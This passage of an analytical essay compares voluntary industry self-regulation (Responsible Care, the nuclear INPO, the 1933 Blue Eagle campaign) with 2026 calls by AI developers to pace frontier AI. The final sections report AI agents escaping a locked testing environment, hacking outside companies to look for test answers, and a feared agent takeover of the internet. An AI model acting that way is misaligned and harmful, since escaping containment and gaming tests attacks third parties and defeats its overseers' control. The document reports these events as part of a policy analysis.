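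To illustrate the formulas with invented figures, suppose both sides discount the future at 5 per cent a year. Private regulation costs the firm 10 a year and a public rule would cost it 15. The regulator values private regulation at 10 a year but a public rule at only 8, because running the rule costs it 2. In equilibrium, the firm acts at a rate of 0.2 a year and the regulator at 0.1. The wait averages three years and four months, with a one-in-three chance of ending in a public rule.

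If running the rule costs the regulator 4 instead of 2, the average wait rises to nearly six years. The chance that the wait ends in a public rule also rises, to 57 per cent, even though rules are more expensive. A regulator that finds rules expensive is willing to wait longer, so the firm can act less often, and the regulator more often has to impose a rule itself.

How a firm's ability to regulate itself affects the firm and the activist depends on whether a regulator is present. With a regulator, a firm that cannot credibly bind itself faces a public rule at once, at a cost of 15 a year. If it gains the ability to regulate itself, it does as well as if it paid only 10. The activist is worse off because it must wait for a rule it would otherwise have had immediately. With the first set of figures, the activist loses a seventh of what regulation is worth to it through this delay.

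These results reverse without a regulator. An activist doesn't boycott a firm that can't make a binding promise, because it has nothing to gain. Once the firm can make one, the activist has reason to boycott it. The firm then loses from either a boycott or private regulation, and the activist is better off. In the version published in 2017, Egorov and Harstad state more generally that private politics helps activists and harms firms when no regulator is active, and does the opposite when one is.

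In the game with a firm, an activist and a regulator, the activist boycotts because a boycott makes the regulator more likely to impose public regulation. The firm adopts private regulation at the same rate whether or not there is a boycott, because that rate depends on what keeps the regulator waiting. This assumes the regulator doesn't mind boycotts in themselves. If it did, the firm would also adopt private regulation faster during a boycott.

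Consumer pressure on firms has had mixed results. In 1995 governments accepted Shell's plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage platform, so Greenpeace appealed to consumers. Sales at Shell's German petrol stations fell by as much as 40 per cent, and the company dropped the plan. Nestlé resisted boycotts over its marketing of baby milk for more than a decade, until regulators in many places intervened.

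Egorov and Harstad (2018), in *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries which are highly competitive*, attribute the difference to competition. Drivers can easily buy the same petrol from another company, whereas Nestlé dominated many of its markets. This explanation is plausible, but Egorov and Harstad chose the two cases themselves, so the cases can only illustrate the theory.

The model's most questionable assumption for voluntary safety commitments is that private regulation is irreversible, since an AI developer can rewrite its safety framework next year. Egorov and Harstad therefore explain when a firm gives in to pressure, but assume that it then keeps its promise. They also model a single firm, which has no rivals to free-ride on. Two American industry programmes give a better idea of what happens after many firms have signed.

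### Responsible Care

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The disaster damaged the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and the unfavourable share rose from 40 to 58 per cent. The industry's own polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another unless they lived within a few miles of a plant.

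The industry's trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, responded in the late 1980s with its Responsible Care programme, which it made a condition of membership. The programme's six codes covered more than 100 management practices, from preventing pollution to talking to neighbours. The codes called for "ongoing reduction" of waste, for example, but set no amount. Each firm set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result.

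The association could expel a firm but never expelled one for failing to comply, and competition law limited the other penalties it could use. One of its board members described the approach as a velvet glove with no iron fist. The association tried to persuade firms mainly through meetings, where executives whose firms had fallen behind might feel embarrassed in front of their peers.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this was enough. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 chemical plants, owned by about 1,500 firms, for the years up to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, and compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant its size in the same branch of the industry. The great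 majority of the firms were outside the association, and these served as the comparison group.

The members were larger and better known than other firms. King and Lenox measured how well known they were by asking business students which companies and brands they recognised. Members also polluted more than similar firms when the programme began, as one would expect if the companies with the most to fear from public opinion were the most eager to join.

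Members improved more slowly than non-members after joining. The gap was statistically significant but modest, at 0.045 a year on a scale where firms' yearly changes typically varied by about 0.4. King and Lenox then ran a stricter test that compared each firm only with itself over time. Members still improved more slowly, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. That test relied on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it had little power. King and Lenox were cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not make members improve faster.

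The chemical industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half in these years, so a company could truthfully report a large reduction since joining Responsible Care. But in one of King and Lenox's comparisons, the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. One explanation they offer is that critics turned their attention to firms outside the programme. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, or had fewer easy improvements left.

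In *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to account for the fact that firms choose whether to join. If firms that find pollution hard to reduce are more likely to sign up, the programme will look worse than it is. To correct for this, they used the circumstances of a firm's other plants, which should affect its decision to join but not the emissions of the plant being studied. In an example from their earlier draft, local pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey may make Dow more likely to join but doesn't directly change what its Louisiana plant emits. The method fails if plants in the same firm share cleaner technology.

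Their data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so membership cancelled more than three years of that decline. The most likely reason is the moral hazard that Lenox described, in which a firm does less once membership has reduced the pressure on it.

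The record on accidents is better. Plants in the programme appear to have had fewer accidents over the same period, although estimates of the reduction range from less than one a year per hundred plants to about three. This difference between accidents and emissions fits the condition above. An explosion destroys the firm's own property and is hard to hide, so preventing one may be worth the money even without a promise. Emissions were public too, but the code set no level for them, so critics had no breach to find.

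The association did not announce until 2002 that independent auditors would have to certify every member, and the requirement took effect in 2005. By then, most of what members were promising had become compulsory. Laws and regulations covered 75 per cent of the programme's activities in 2002, up from 13 per cent in 1988.

If a lack of checking had been the main fault, certification should have reduced emissions and accidents. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) compared emissions from 821 plants inside and outside the programme, before and after it introduced certification, using figures from 1996 to 2010. They found no statistically discernible effect. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no such effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants.

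The auditors checked that a company had a management system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, but a plant could have an excellent system and unambitious goals. Certification therefore raised the chance of discovering missing paperwork and did much less to expose heavy polluters. This can't be the whole explanation, since ISO 14001 also certifies management systems and had more encouraging results. Firms that seek out a certificate may differ from firms whose trade association requires one.

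The American Chemistry Council still publishes its members' progress. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2024) reports that members had cut sulphur oxide emissions by 45 per cent since 2017, while hazardous air pollutants had risen by 2 per cent. Without figures for similar firms outside the programme, readers cannot tell whether membership affected either figure.

Responsible Care did protect the chemical industry's shared reputation, which was one of its declared aims, while its members' emissions compared badly with those of other firms. Barnett and King found that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical firm did more damage to the others than before, and that this damage shrank once the programme began. As King and Lenox point out, a trade association can protect its members by changing how people see the industry, whereas fishermen who share a fishery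 have to catch fewer fish.

### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Before the end of the year, the companies that ran America's nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another, though no law required it. They had seen that an accident at one of their plants could close them all. INPO's founding chairman said that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee". In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Rees judged the institute a surprising success.

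The companies also had a direct financial tie, because under the Price-Anderson Act every reactor operator in the country has to contribute if damages from an accident exceed the responsible plant's insurance. Jack Devanney, an engineer who blogs about nuclear power, argues that this made the companies one another's insurers, and that they realised it only after Three Mile Island.

*NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations*, a 1991 GAO report, notes that INPO evaluates plants periodically. Its teams include experienced staff on loan from other companies, who are hard to mislead about work they do at their own plants. The teams spend days or weeks watching operators, examining maintenance and questioning managers, and they compare what they find with the industry's best practice rather than the legal minimum.

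After an inspection, INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It does not publish the rating, but chief executives learn at private meetings how their plants compare with everyone else's. An executive whose plant does badly has to face peers who understand what the rating means and whose own businesses are at risk because of that plant. Confidentiality also makes staff more willing to talk about their mistakes, since what they tell an inspector will not appear in a newspaper.

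Insurance adds a financial penalty, because the industry's mutual insurer takes INPO's ratings into account when it sets premiums. A poor rating therefore costs a plant money even if nothing goes wrong. Devanney maintains that a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance at all, which would make membership voluntary only in a narrow legal sense.

INPO can turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. INPO normally deals with a weak plant privately, but King and Lenox report that it twice passed its own assessment to the commission. The commission then carried out its own inspection, and in one case it ordered a plant to shut down. Rees called the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Every company knew that it could intervene, though it rarely had to.

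In terms of the condition, INPO had a high d, because its inspectors were expert and had access to the plant, and a very large L, because a closed reactor earns nothing. Its R came from fellow executives and insurers. The public played almost no part, because it could not see the ratings and so could not reward or punish companies for them. Public alarm after Three Mile Island helped create the institute, but the continuing pressure on companies to keep their promises came from their peers.

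The cost of compliance was also unusually easy to bear. Most of these companies were regional monopolies whose prices state governments regulated, so they could often pass the cost of safety on to customers and did not lose business to less careful rivals. Because they did not compete for customers, they could also share what they learned. AI developers are also few, but they compete for the same customers, and one developer can profit from another's safety technique or delay.

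The evidence that INPO worked is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care did not. Wolak and Taylor, two economists who compared how the nuclear and financial industries manage risk, credit INPO's monitoring and incentives with part of nuclear power's relative success. American plants did become more reliable in the 1980s and 1990s. But every nuclear operator joined INPO, so researchers have no similar plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note that this is a general difficulty with programmes in concentrated industries. The commission also tightened its rules after 1979, and nobody can say with much confidence how much INPO and the tighter rules each contributed.

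Critics have also doubted whether the commission was as frightening as Rees believed. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, collected complaints from inside the agency. The title comes from an NRC official who protested in 1987 that the commission had given in to industry pressure and essentially left the industry to regulate itself. A regulator that trusts a private inspector may stop looking closely, which gives companies less to fear. INPO's ratings are confidential, so outsiders would find it hard to tell whether this had happened.

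## The Blue Eagle campaign of 1933: a mass appeal for voluntary industry codes

Unlike INPO, which worked out of public view, the US government appealed directly to the public in the summer of 1933. It asked millions of employers to sign a voluntary agreement on wages and hours, and asked their customers to shop only with those who had signed. The campaign closely fits the mobilisation model.

The promises were about pay, working hours and prices, not safety, and the law behind them helped firms limit competition. Both facts weaken the comparison with AI. But there are monthly figures on what firms did before, during and after the campaign, and such data is rare for a mass appeal.

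### The law and the agreement

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in March 1933, about a quarter of American workers had no job. In April the Senate passed a bill to limit the working week to 30 hours, so that more people could share the available work. Roosevelt's officials thought this too drastic and drafted the National Industrial Recovery Act as an alternative. Congress passed it in June.

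The Act invited each industry to write a "code of fair competition", which had to set minimum wages and maximum hours and could also regulate prices and output. Once the president approved a code, it bound every firm in the industry. Violators could face a $500 fine for each day of the offence, or up to six months in prison. In return, the codes were exempt from the antitrust laws, according to a digest by the International Labour Office. The digest also lists a harsher power to license firms and revoke the licences of those that competed unfairly, but Roosevelt never used it.

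Writing the codes took time, and only three industries had one by late July, according to the economist Jason Taylor's *Deconstructing the Monolith* (2019). Those industries employed about 550,000 people, whereas the codes eventually covered 22 million. The president could not impose codes without public hearings, so the administration turned to a section of the Act that allowed voluntary agreements with individual employers.

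*The President's Reemployment Agreement* (Roosevelt, 1933) asked every employer to promise a maximum week of 35 hours for factory workers and 40 for office and shop staff. Factory workers would earn at least 40 cents an hour in most cases, and other staff usually at least $12 to $15 a week, depending on the size of the town. Signers also promised not to employ children under 16, with small exceptions, not to raise prices by more than their costs required, and to buy from other firms that had signed.

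The agreement was meant to share out work. A firm that cut its week from 45 hours to 35 would need more people to produce the same amount, and officials hoped that higher hourly pay would give workers more to spend. The agreement ran until the end of 1933 or until a code replaced it, and signers promised to help get their industry's code submitted by 1 September. Like the White House commitments of 2023, it was a stopgap until binding rules were in place, but in 1933 those rules followed soon after.

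### The emblem in the window

An employer who signed the President's Reemployment Agreement could display the Blue Eagle, an emblem with the words "We Do Our Part". Roosevelt compared it to the badges soldiers wear in a night attack so that they don't fire on their comrades. A newspaper notice, *Official Explanation of the President's Reemployment Agreement* (1933), explained that employers could earn the emblem by signing, shortening hours, raising wages, employing no children and cooperating with the president.

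The employer mailed the signed agreement to the government and, after changing wages and hours, took a signed certificate of compliance to the post office. The post office checked that he had signed the papers but did not check what he paid his staff. The clerk then gave him posters and stickers and added the firm to a publicly displayed "honor roll", which many local newspapers reprinted.

The National Recovery Administration (NRA), the agency in charge, hired an organiser of First World War bond drives to run the publicity. The NRA's head, Hugh Johnson, a retired general, said that "our first and chief reliance is on public opinion". He warned that a firm that lost its eagle would face "a sentence of economic death". Officials avoided the word "boycott", but they told shoppers every day to shop at businesses that displayed the eagle. They aimed much of the message at women, who did most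 of the family shopping.

Shoppers had their own pledge, a Statement of Cooperation promising to support employers who belonged to the NRA. According to *Fluctuations in Weekly Hours and Total Hours Worked* (Neumann, Taylor and Fishback, 2013), the agency sent 1.5 million volunteers door to door in late August to collect 20 million signatures. Signers received stickers for their windows and pins for their lapels. In Elyria, Ohio, only 68 of about 10,000 households refused to sign. Signing was easier than refusing with a neighbour waiting on the doorstep, and nobody checked afterwards where the signers shopped.

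Cities also held parades. In Detroit, 15,000 people marched, led by 500 young women who had found work as sales clerks in the previous four weeks. The largest parade, in New York on 13 September, lasted more than nine and a half hours. Historians usually estimate that about 250,000 people marched. The crowd was 1.5 million according to Taylor's book and two million according to Johnson's memoirs.

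By mid-September the NRA estimated that 85 per cent of employers had signed the agreement or were working under a code. In all, 2.3 million employers with 16.3 million workers signed, even though the programme raised most members' costs.

Volunteer boards in each town were supposed to handle complaints. They could invite an employer to explain himself, but could not make him attend or answer questions. If persuasion failed, the case went to Washington, and only officials there could order a firm to return its Blue Eagle to the postmaster.

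### Jobs, hours and pay

The administration had predicted five to six million new jobs by early September. In mid-October it announced three million, based largely on counts by its own volunteers. It then sent every business a postcard asking for its staff numbers in June and October. The 643,000 usable replies showed that employment had risen 15.6 per cent, but employers who had taken people on had more reason to reply.

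The monthly manufacturing statistics collected in Taylor's book are more reliable. They show a sharp change as soon as the agreement took effect on 1 August.

| Manufacturing | July 1933 | September 1933 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average hourly earnings | 45.6 cents | 53.6 cents | +17.5% |
| Average weekly hours, men | 42.9 | 36.2 | −15.6% |
| People employed | 6.15 million | 6.86 million | +11.5% |
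| Total hours worked per week | 264 million | 249 million | −5.7% |

More people had jobs while the total amount of work fell, as would be expected from work-sharing. But industry had been recovering since the spring, so some of these people would have found jobs anyway.

Taylor (2011), in *Work-sharing During the Great Depression*, used data that followed many industries over time to separate the effects of shorter hours and higher hourly wages. He estimated that shorter hours alone created nearly 2.5 million jobs in about four months. Higher wages made workers more expensive and cancelled close to half of that gain, leaving about 1.3 million jobs. Most of the remaining gain disappeared when the industry codes replaced the agreement.

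A simpler comparison in his book supports the first part of this. If the agreement was responsible, wages should have risen most where they had been lowest, and hours should have fallen most where they had been longest. Between May 1933 and May 1934, hourly pay rose by 42.7 per cent in the seven lowest-paid of fourteen industries and by 25.6 per cent in the other seven. The working week fell by 15.2 per cent in industries where it had been above 40 hours and rose slightly in the rest. But many of these industries had codes by May 1934, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the agreement from that of the codes.

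Fishback, Vickers and Ziebarth (2024), in *Labor Market Effects of Workweek Restrictions*, studied individual plants and found that those that used to run long weeks bunched up at the limit on hours, as expected if the limit worked. AEA's *Origins of the 40-hour workweek* (2024), a summary of the research, reports that the share of steelworks within two hours of the limit more than doubled between July and September. Fishback and his colleagues compared the jobs lost at plants above the limit with those gained just below it, and estimated that employment rose by about 24 per cent in August alone.

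That figure is best read as an upper bound, because it leaves out plants with much shorter weeks, which the policy may have harmed indirectly. The gains lasted through October and then gradually declined. Workers who already had jobs also paid part of the cost. In industries with long weeks, hourly pay rose faster than elsewhere, but weekly earnings still fell relative to other industries.

### Why firms stopped complying

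Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, explain both the early compliance and its collapse with a condition much like the one in the previous section. In simplified notation, a firm complies when

p₁B + p₂F ≥ G + W

B is the business a firm would lose if it lost its eagle, and p₁ is the chance of losing the eagle. F is the loss from a fine or prison sentence, and p₂ is the chance of that punishment. On the other side, G is the extra profit from undercutting rivals who obey the rules, and W is the cost of complying, which was mainly higher wages.

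The fine never changed, and Taylor and Klein find little sign that actual enforcement did either. They argue that firms instead changed their beliefs about B, p₁ and p₂. At first, employers expected punishment. Those who expected it least cheated first, and when nothing happened to them, other employers lowered their own estimates. The man who ran the lumber code gave much the same account in 1935, writing that most of his industry had complied out of fear until unpunished violators grew "more brazen" and encouraged others.

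No firm lost its Blue Eagle in the first ten weeks. In October 1933 the NRA took one from a restaurant owner in Gary, Indiana, after all forty of his employees had complained. He promised to win it back. The next day the NRA took another from the owner of a beauty shop in New Rochelle, New York, who simply handed it over.

By May 1935 the NRA's offices had processed 155,102 complaints. They judged 88,872 valid and settled them locally with persuasion and threats. They sent 7,136 to Washington, and 564 reached a court. Taylor's book reports 2,914 orders to give up the eagle, far more than the handful of famous cases suggests but few compared with the 2.3 million signers.

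In Lincoln, Nebraska, many more employers signed than complied. A local newspaper reported in September 1933 that 94 per cent of the city's employers had signed. In December the compliance board resigned because officials in Washington had ignored the cases it sent. The board estimated that only 30 per cent of firms were obeying the codes, although most still displayed the eagle. The board was frustrated and may have exaggerated the problem, but even if the true rate was twice as high, the eagle would have been a poor guide for shoppers.

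Shoppers could see the emblem, the price of bread and a shop's opening hours. When many grocers closed earlier to avoid hiring more staff, the A&P chain advertised that it was keeping its normal hours. But most of what employers had promised concerned the payroll, which customers could not see, so much of the detection was left to employees. In New York State, officials received 968 complaints in four days that August, mostly from workers who said they were earning less than the agreement required. Breaches came to light quite often, but employers seldom faced consequences.

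The emblem also became easier to keep. The agreement was due to expire in December, but Roosevelt's *Executive Order 6515* offered to extend it to the end of April 1934. An employer who had already signed could accept by continuing to display the eagle, so the emblem that was meant to show an employer had made the promise became a way of making it.

To measure employers' faith in the Blue Eagle, Taylor and Klein counted how many of the first 25 advertisements in each of eight newspapers carried it each week. The share peaked at 44 per cent in September and October 1933, had halved by January 1934 and was about 5 per cent in 1935. There tended to be more complaints about breaches of the codes' trading rules when fewer advertisements carried the eagle (a correlation of −0.61). Taylor and Klein acknowledge that the breaches may have caused the eagle's decline rather than the reverse, since firms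 that had stopped obeying the codes had less reason to display it.

It is unclear whether shoppers ever boycotted any business on a large scale. Henry Ford refused to sign the agreement or the car industry's code. Newspapers attacked him, Chevrolet and Chrysler advertised their own eagles, and several state governments stopped buying his cars, but Ford kept its market share. Taylor argues that customers knew Ford already met or exceeded the code on wages and hours, so they did not hold the missing emblem against him. That is plausible, but Ford could also have kept its share because few customers cared about the eagle.

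For a time, this may not have mattered. Taylor points out in *Buy Now! Buy Here!* that owners' beliefs were more important than shoppers' behaviour. An owner who feared a boycott would raise wages even if his customers thought only about price. But owners could protect themselves from a boycott by acting together. In November 1933, 17 of the 20 restaurants in Chambersburg, Pennsylvania, gave up their eagles at the same time, leaving customers who supported the campaign only three places to eat out.

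### The codes and *Schechter Poultry*

The meaning of the eagle changed as codes replaced the agreement. The agreement mostly covered how employers treated their workers, but many codes also protected firms from competition. More than 400 codes required firms to file their prices openly and give notice of any change, so that rivals could match a price cut before it won any customers. The steel code banned new blast furnaces. In November 1934 a baker in Washington lost his eagle for selling bread at five cents a loaf when other bakers had agreed on six. Shoppers who then avoided his shop out of patriotism would have been helping the other bakers fix the price.

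In March 1934 Roosevelt set up a review board under the lawyer Clarence Darrow, which reported that the codes favoured monopolies at the expense of small businesses. The share of advertisements with the eagle dropped again around the time of the report.

The Supreme Court ended the programme on 27 May 1935 in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States*. The government had prosecuted the Schechter brothers, who ran kosher slaughterhouses in Brooklyn, under the poultry code. The charges included breaking its wage and hour rules, letting customers choose individual birds and selling an unfit chicken. The Court unanimously overturned the convictions. It held that Congress had given the president almost unlimited power to make law, and that the Schechters' wages and local sales affected trade between states too indirectly for Congress to regulate them.

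The government had stressed industry's cooperation in writing the codes. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied that the plan was not simply voluntary, because it used lawmaking power to coerce people. The ruling therefore concerned compulsory codes and left open whether a president may ask for promises and publicise them. But it struck down the Act on which the agreement rested. Congress soon passed the National Labor Relations Act to preserve one part of that Act, workers' right to bargain collectively (Neumann and Taylor, 2012).

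### What the appeal achieved without the codes

The fastest changes came in the late summer of 1933, when few industries had a binding code. In Taylor and Klein's figures for 30 industries, real hourly earnings grew about 2.7 percentage points a month faster than usual between July 1933 and the approval of an industry's code. They found no statistically significant extra growth once the code was in force, though the codes may still have helped to hold wages at their new level. When the Court struck down the Act, hourly pay in manufacturing was 31 per cent higher than in July 1933.

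Public pressure accounts for only part of the early change. Employers who signed in August expected a binding code within months and had just seen the Senate vote for a 30-hour week. Many also wanted a code, since it would let them fix prices legally. An industry that found the voluntary agreement too strict could ask to use easier terms, but only terms from a code it had already submitted, which gave firms a reason to hurry the compulsory rules along.

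An earlier attempt at work-sharing had far less publicity and no emblem for shops to display. From November 1929, President Herbert Hoover asked leading industrialists to shorten hours instead of dismissing people. The average work week in manufacturing fell from 44.5 hours in June 1930 to 32.8 in June 1932. But orders were collapsing, so firms had a financial reason to cut hours regardless of Hoover's request.

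Neumann and colleagues found that under Roosevelt's agreement, the working week typically shortened even in industries where total work was growing. They found this in no other period they measured, going back to 1920. This is probably the best evidence that the campaign changed how firms behaved.

The shorter working week partly outlasted the campaign and the Act. Firms were ignoring the 35-hour limit within months, and the average week rose from 35.7 hours under the codes to 38.7 in the two years after the ruling. But the weeks of 50 or 60 hours that many plants had worked before August 1933 did not become the norm again. The Fair Labor Standards Act of 1938 wrote a 40-hour standard into law.

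### The Food Administration and Whip Inflation Now

Hoover had run a mass appeal of his own during the First World War, as head of the US Food Administration. In 1917 and 1918 he asked households to waste less and to go without wheat or meat on certain days, so that the country could send more food to its allies and army. Hundreds of thousands of volunteers went door to door with pledge cards, and more than ten million families signed and received a card to display in the window.

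Food shipments to Europe roughly doubled within a year, and by official figures American food consumption fell about 15 per cent. These are national totals, so we can't tell from them whether families who signed ate less than families who didn't. Food prices also rose steeply, which would have cut consumption even without a pledge. Hoover relied on persuasion only for households. He could license food dealers and close down those who broke his rules, and the government guaranteed farmers a price for wheat.

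President Gerald Ford had much less backing when he launched Whip Inflation Now in October 1974, with prices rising by about 12 per cent a year. He asked Americans to drive less, turn down their heating, waste less food and enlist as "inflation fighters" by returning a form. In November a citizens' committee added pledges similar to those of 1933, for businesses to hold or reduce their prices and for shoppers to buy, when possible, only goods whose prices had not risen.

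More than 100,000 people sent in the form, and the campaign's red "WIN" buttons became famous. But people could wear a button without changing their behaviour, and no agency checked the prices of businesses that made the pledge or could take anything away from them. The White House counted letters but had no measure of the campaign's effect on prices. Inflation fell to about 7 per cent in 1975, but a severe recession explains the fall far better than the campaign does. By January 1975 Ford had turned to fighting the recession and was asking Congress for a tax cut to increase consumer spending.

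## How AI developers and governments have appealed to the public

In 2026 the heads of the largest AI developers, and later the presidents of the United States and France, spoke publicly about slowing AI development or making it safer. Unlike Gerald Ford, they mostly did not tell ordinary people what to do. Their appeals went through the four stages that Cobb, Ross and Ross describe, though not strictly in order.

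### The employees' statement

On 28 July, staff of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the systems, and that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They did not ask for a pause or for any current project to stop, as Infobae's *Empleados de OpenAI, Anthropic y Google piden poder frenar la inteligencia artificial* (2026) pointed out.

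The list of signatories had grown to 1,324 names by early August (quoted in Willison, 2026). It included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, so some of the signatories described as employees were company leaders. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement within hours. The next day Altman told reporters that he had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Company leaders and officials had therefore been discussing the issue before most people heard of it, as usually happens during initiation in the mobilisation model.

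The statement left the details open, and the signatories disagreed about them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* includes some of their personal comments. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred having a plan to panicking. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the tools voluntarily before the government became involved.

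Cobb and Elder observed that loosely defined issues spread more easily. This case fits, since a more exact request would probably have lost some of these signatories. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces OpenAI's equally loose endorsement, in which the company expected the world to need pacing "at some point in the future".

### From a request to particular demands

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though without halting training. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer. The second was that OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves, had attacked outside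 companies without being asked to. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps. The first, embedded evaluators, would give a team from an outside organisation such as METR continuing access to a company, much like an employee's. The Los Angeles Times reported that this means offices, badges and company laptops. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic promised to take this step whether or not anyone else did.

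Under the second step, democratic coordination, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wrote that because laws take time, companies should voluntarily set standards together in the meantime.

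The last step, global coordination, would involve authoritarian governments, above all China's. Amodei thought a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on, followed by testing before release, a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, and finally a full pause.

Like INPO's inspectors, embedded evaluators would be more likely to discover a broken promise. But the public will learn of it only if the evaluators are allowed to publish what they find. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute, told the Los Angeles Times that until companies settle and publish the terms, the arrangement remains "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled".

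Three of Amodei's rivals replied quickly. Altman agreed with him and was the only one of them to make a commitment, promising that OpenAI would admit evaluators on similar terms. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also expressed support. Elon Musk of xAI wrote only "Dario is right".

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from public release. This concession is limited, because a developer can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, which was the first of Amodei's two worries.

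In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. He proposed principles for legislation and described several steps Anthropic had taken without waiting for a law. It had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model does what its developers intend). It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

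Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that is right, the delay is valuable mainly as an example that other companies might follow.

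The same day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company could go beyond one only after showing that its safeguards were adequate, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing the limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

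Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to cooperate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. More than four months after endorsing pacing, the two companies still disagreed about how to measure capabilities, and few people outside the industry could follow the argument well enough to take a side.

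### How the issue spread

AI incidents had already attracted attention. In April, Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had taught itself to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected for almost two decades. On 21 July, a week before the employees' statement, OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment during a test of hacking skill and hacked into at least two companies, Modal Labs and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's account in The Decoder, the agents used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet and concluded that Hugging Face might hold the test answers.

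The break-in almost fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, but OpenAI knew about it before telling the public and could decide how to present it. The damage was also small, and Amodei admitted that this made the incident easy to dismiss.

News coverage simplified the employees' request. They had asked for tools to slow AI development, but CNN ran the headline *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Some signatories would have refused to sign a call for a slowdown. Bloomberg, NBC News, Reuters and Politico also covered the statement, according to a list in The AI Daily Brief.

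The resignation mentioned earlier probably reached far more people. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. A view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the figure doesn't measure how many people read it or agreed with it.

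Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left before he was entitled to any of his shares, so he had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor, but he feared what would happen as the pressure to win increased. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan.

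Coxon ended by asking AI researchers whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without rigorously understanding its mind. Members of the public could read this appeal, but they had no such decision to make.

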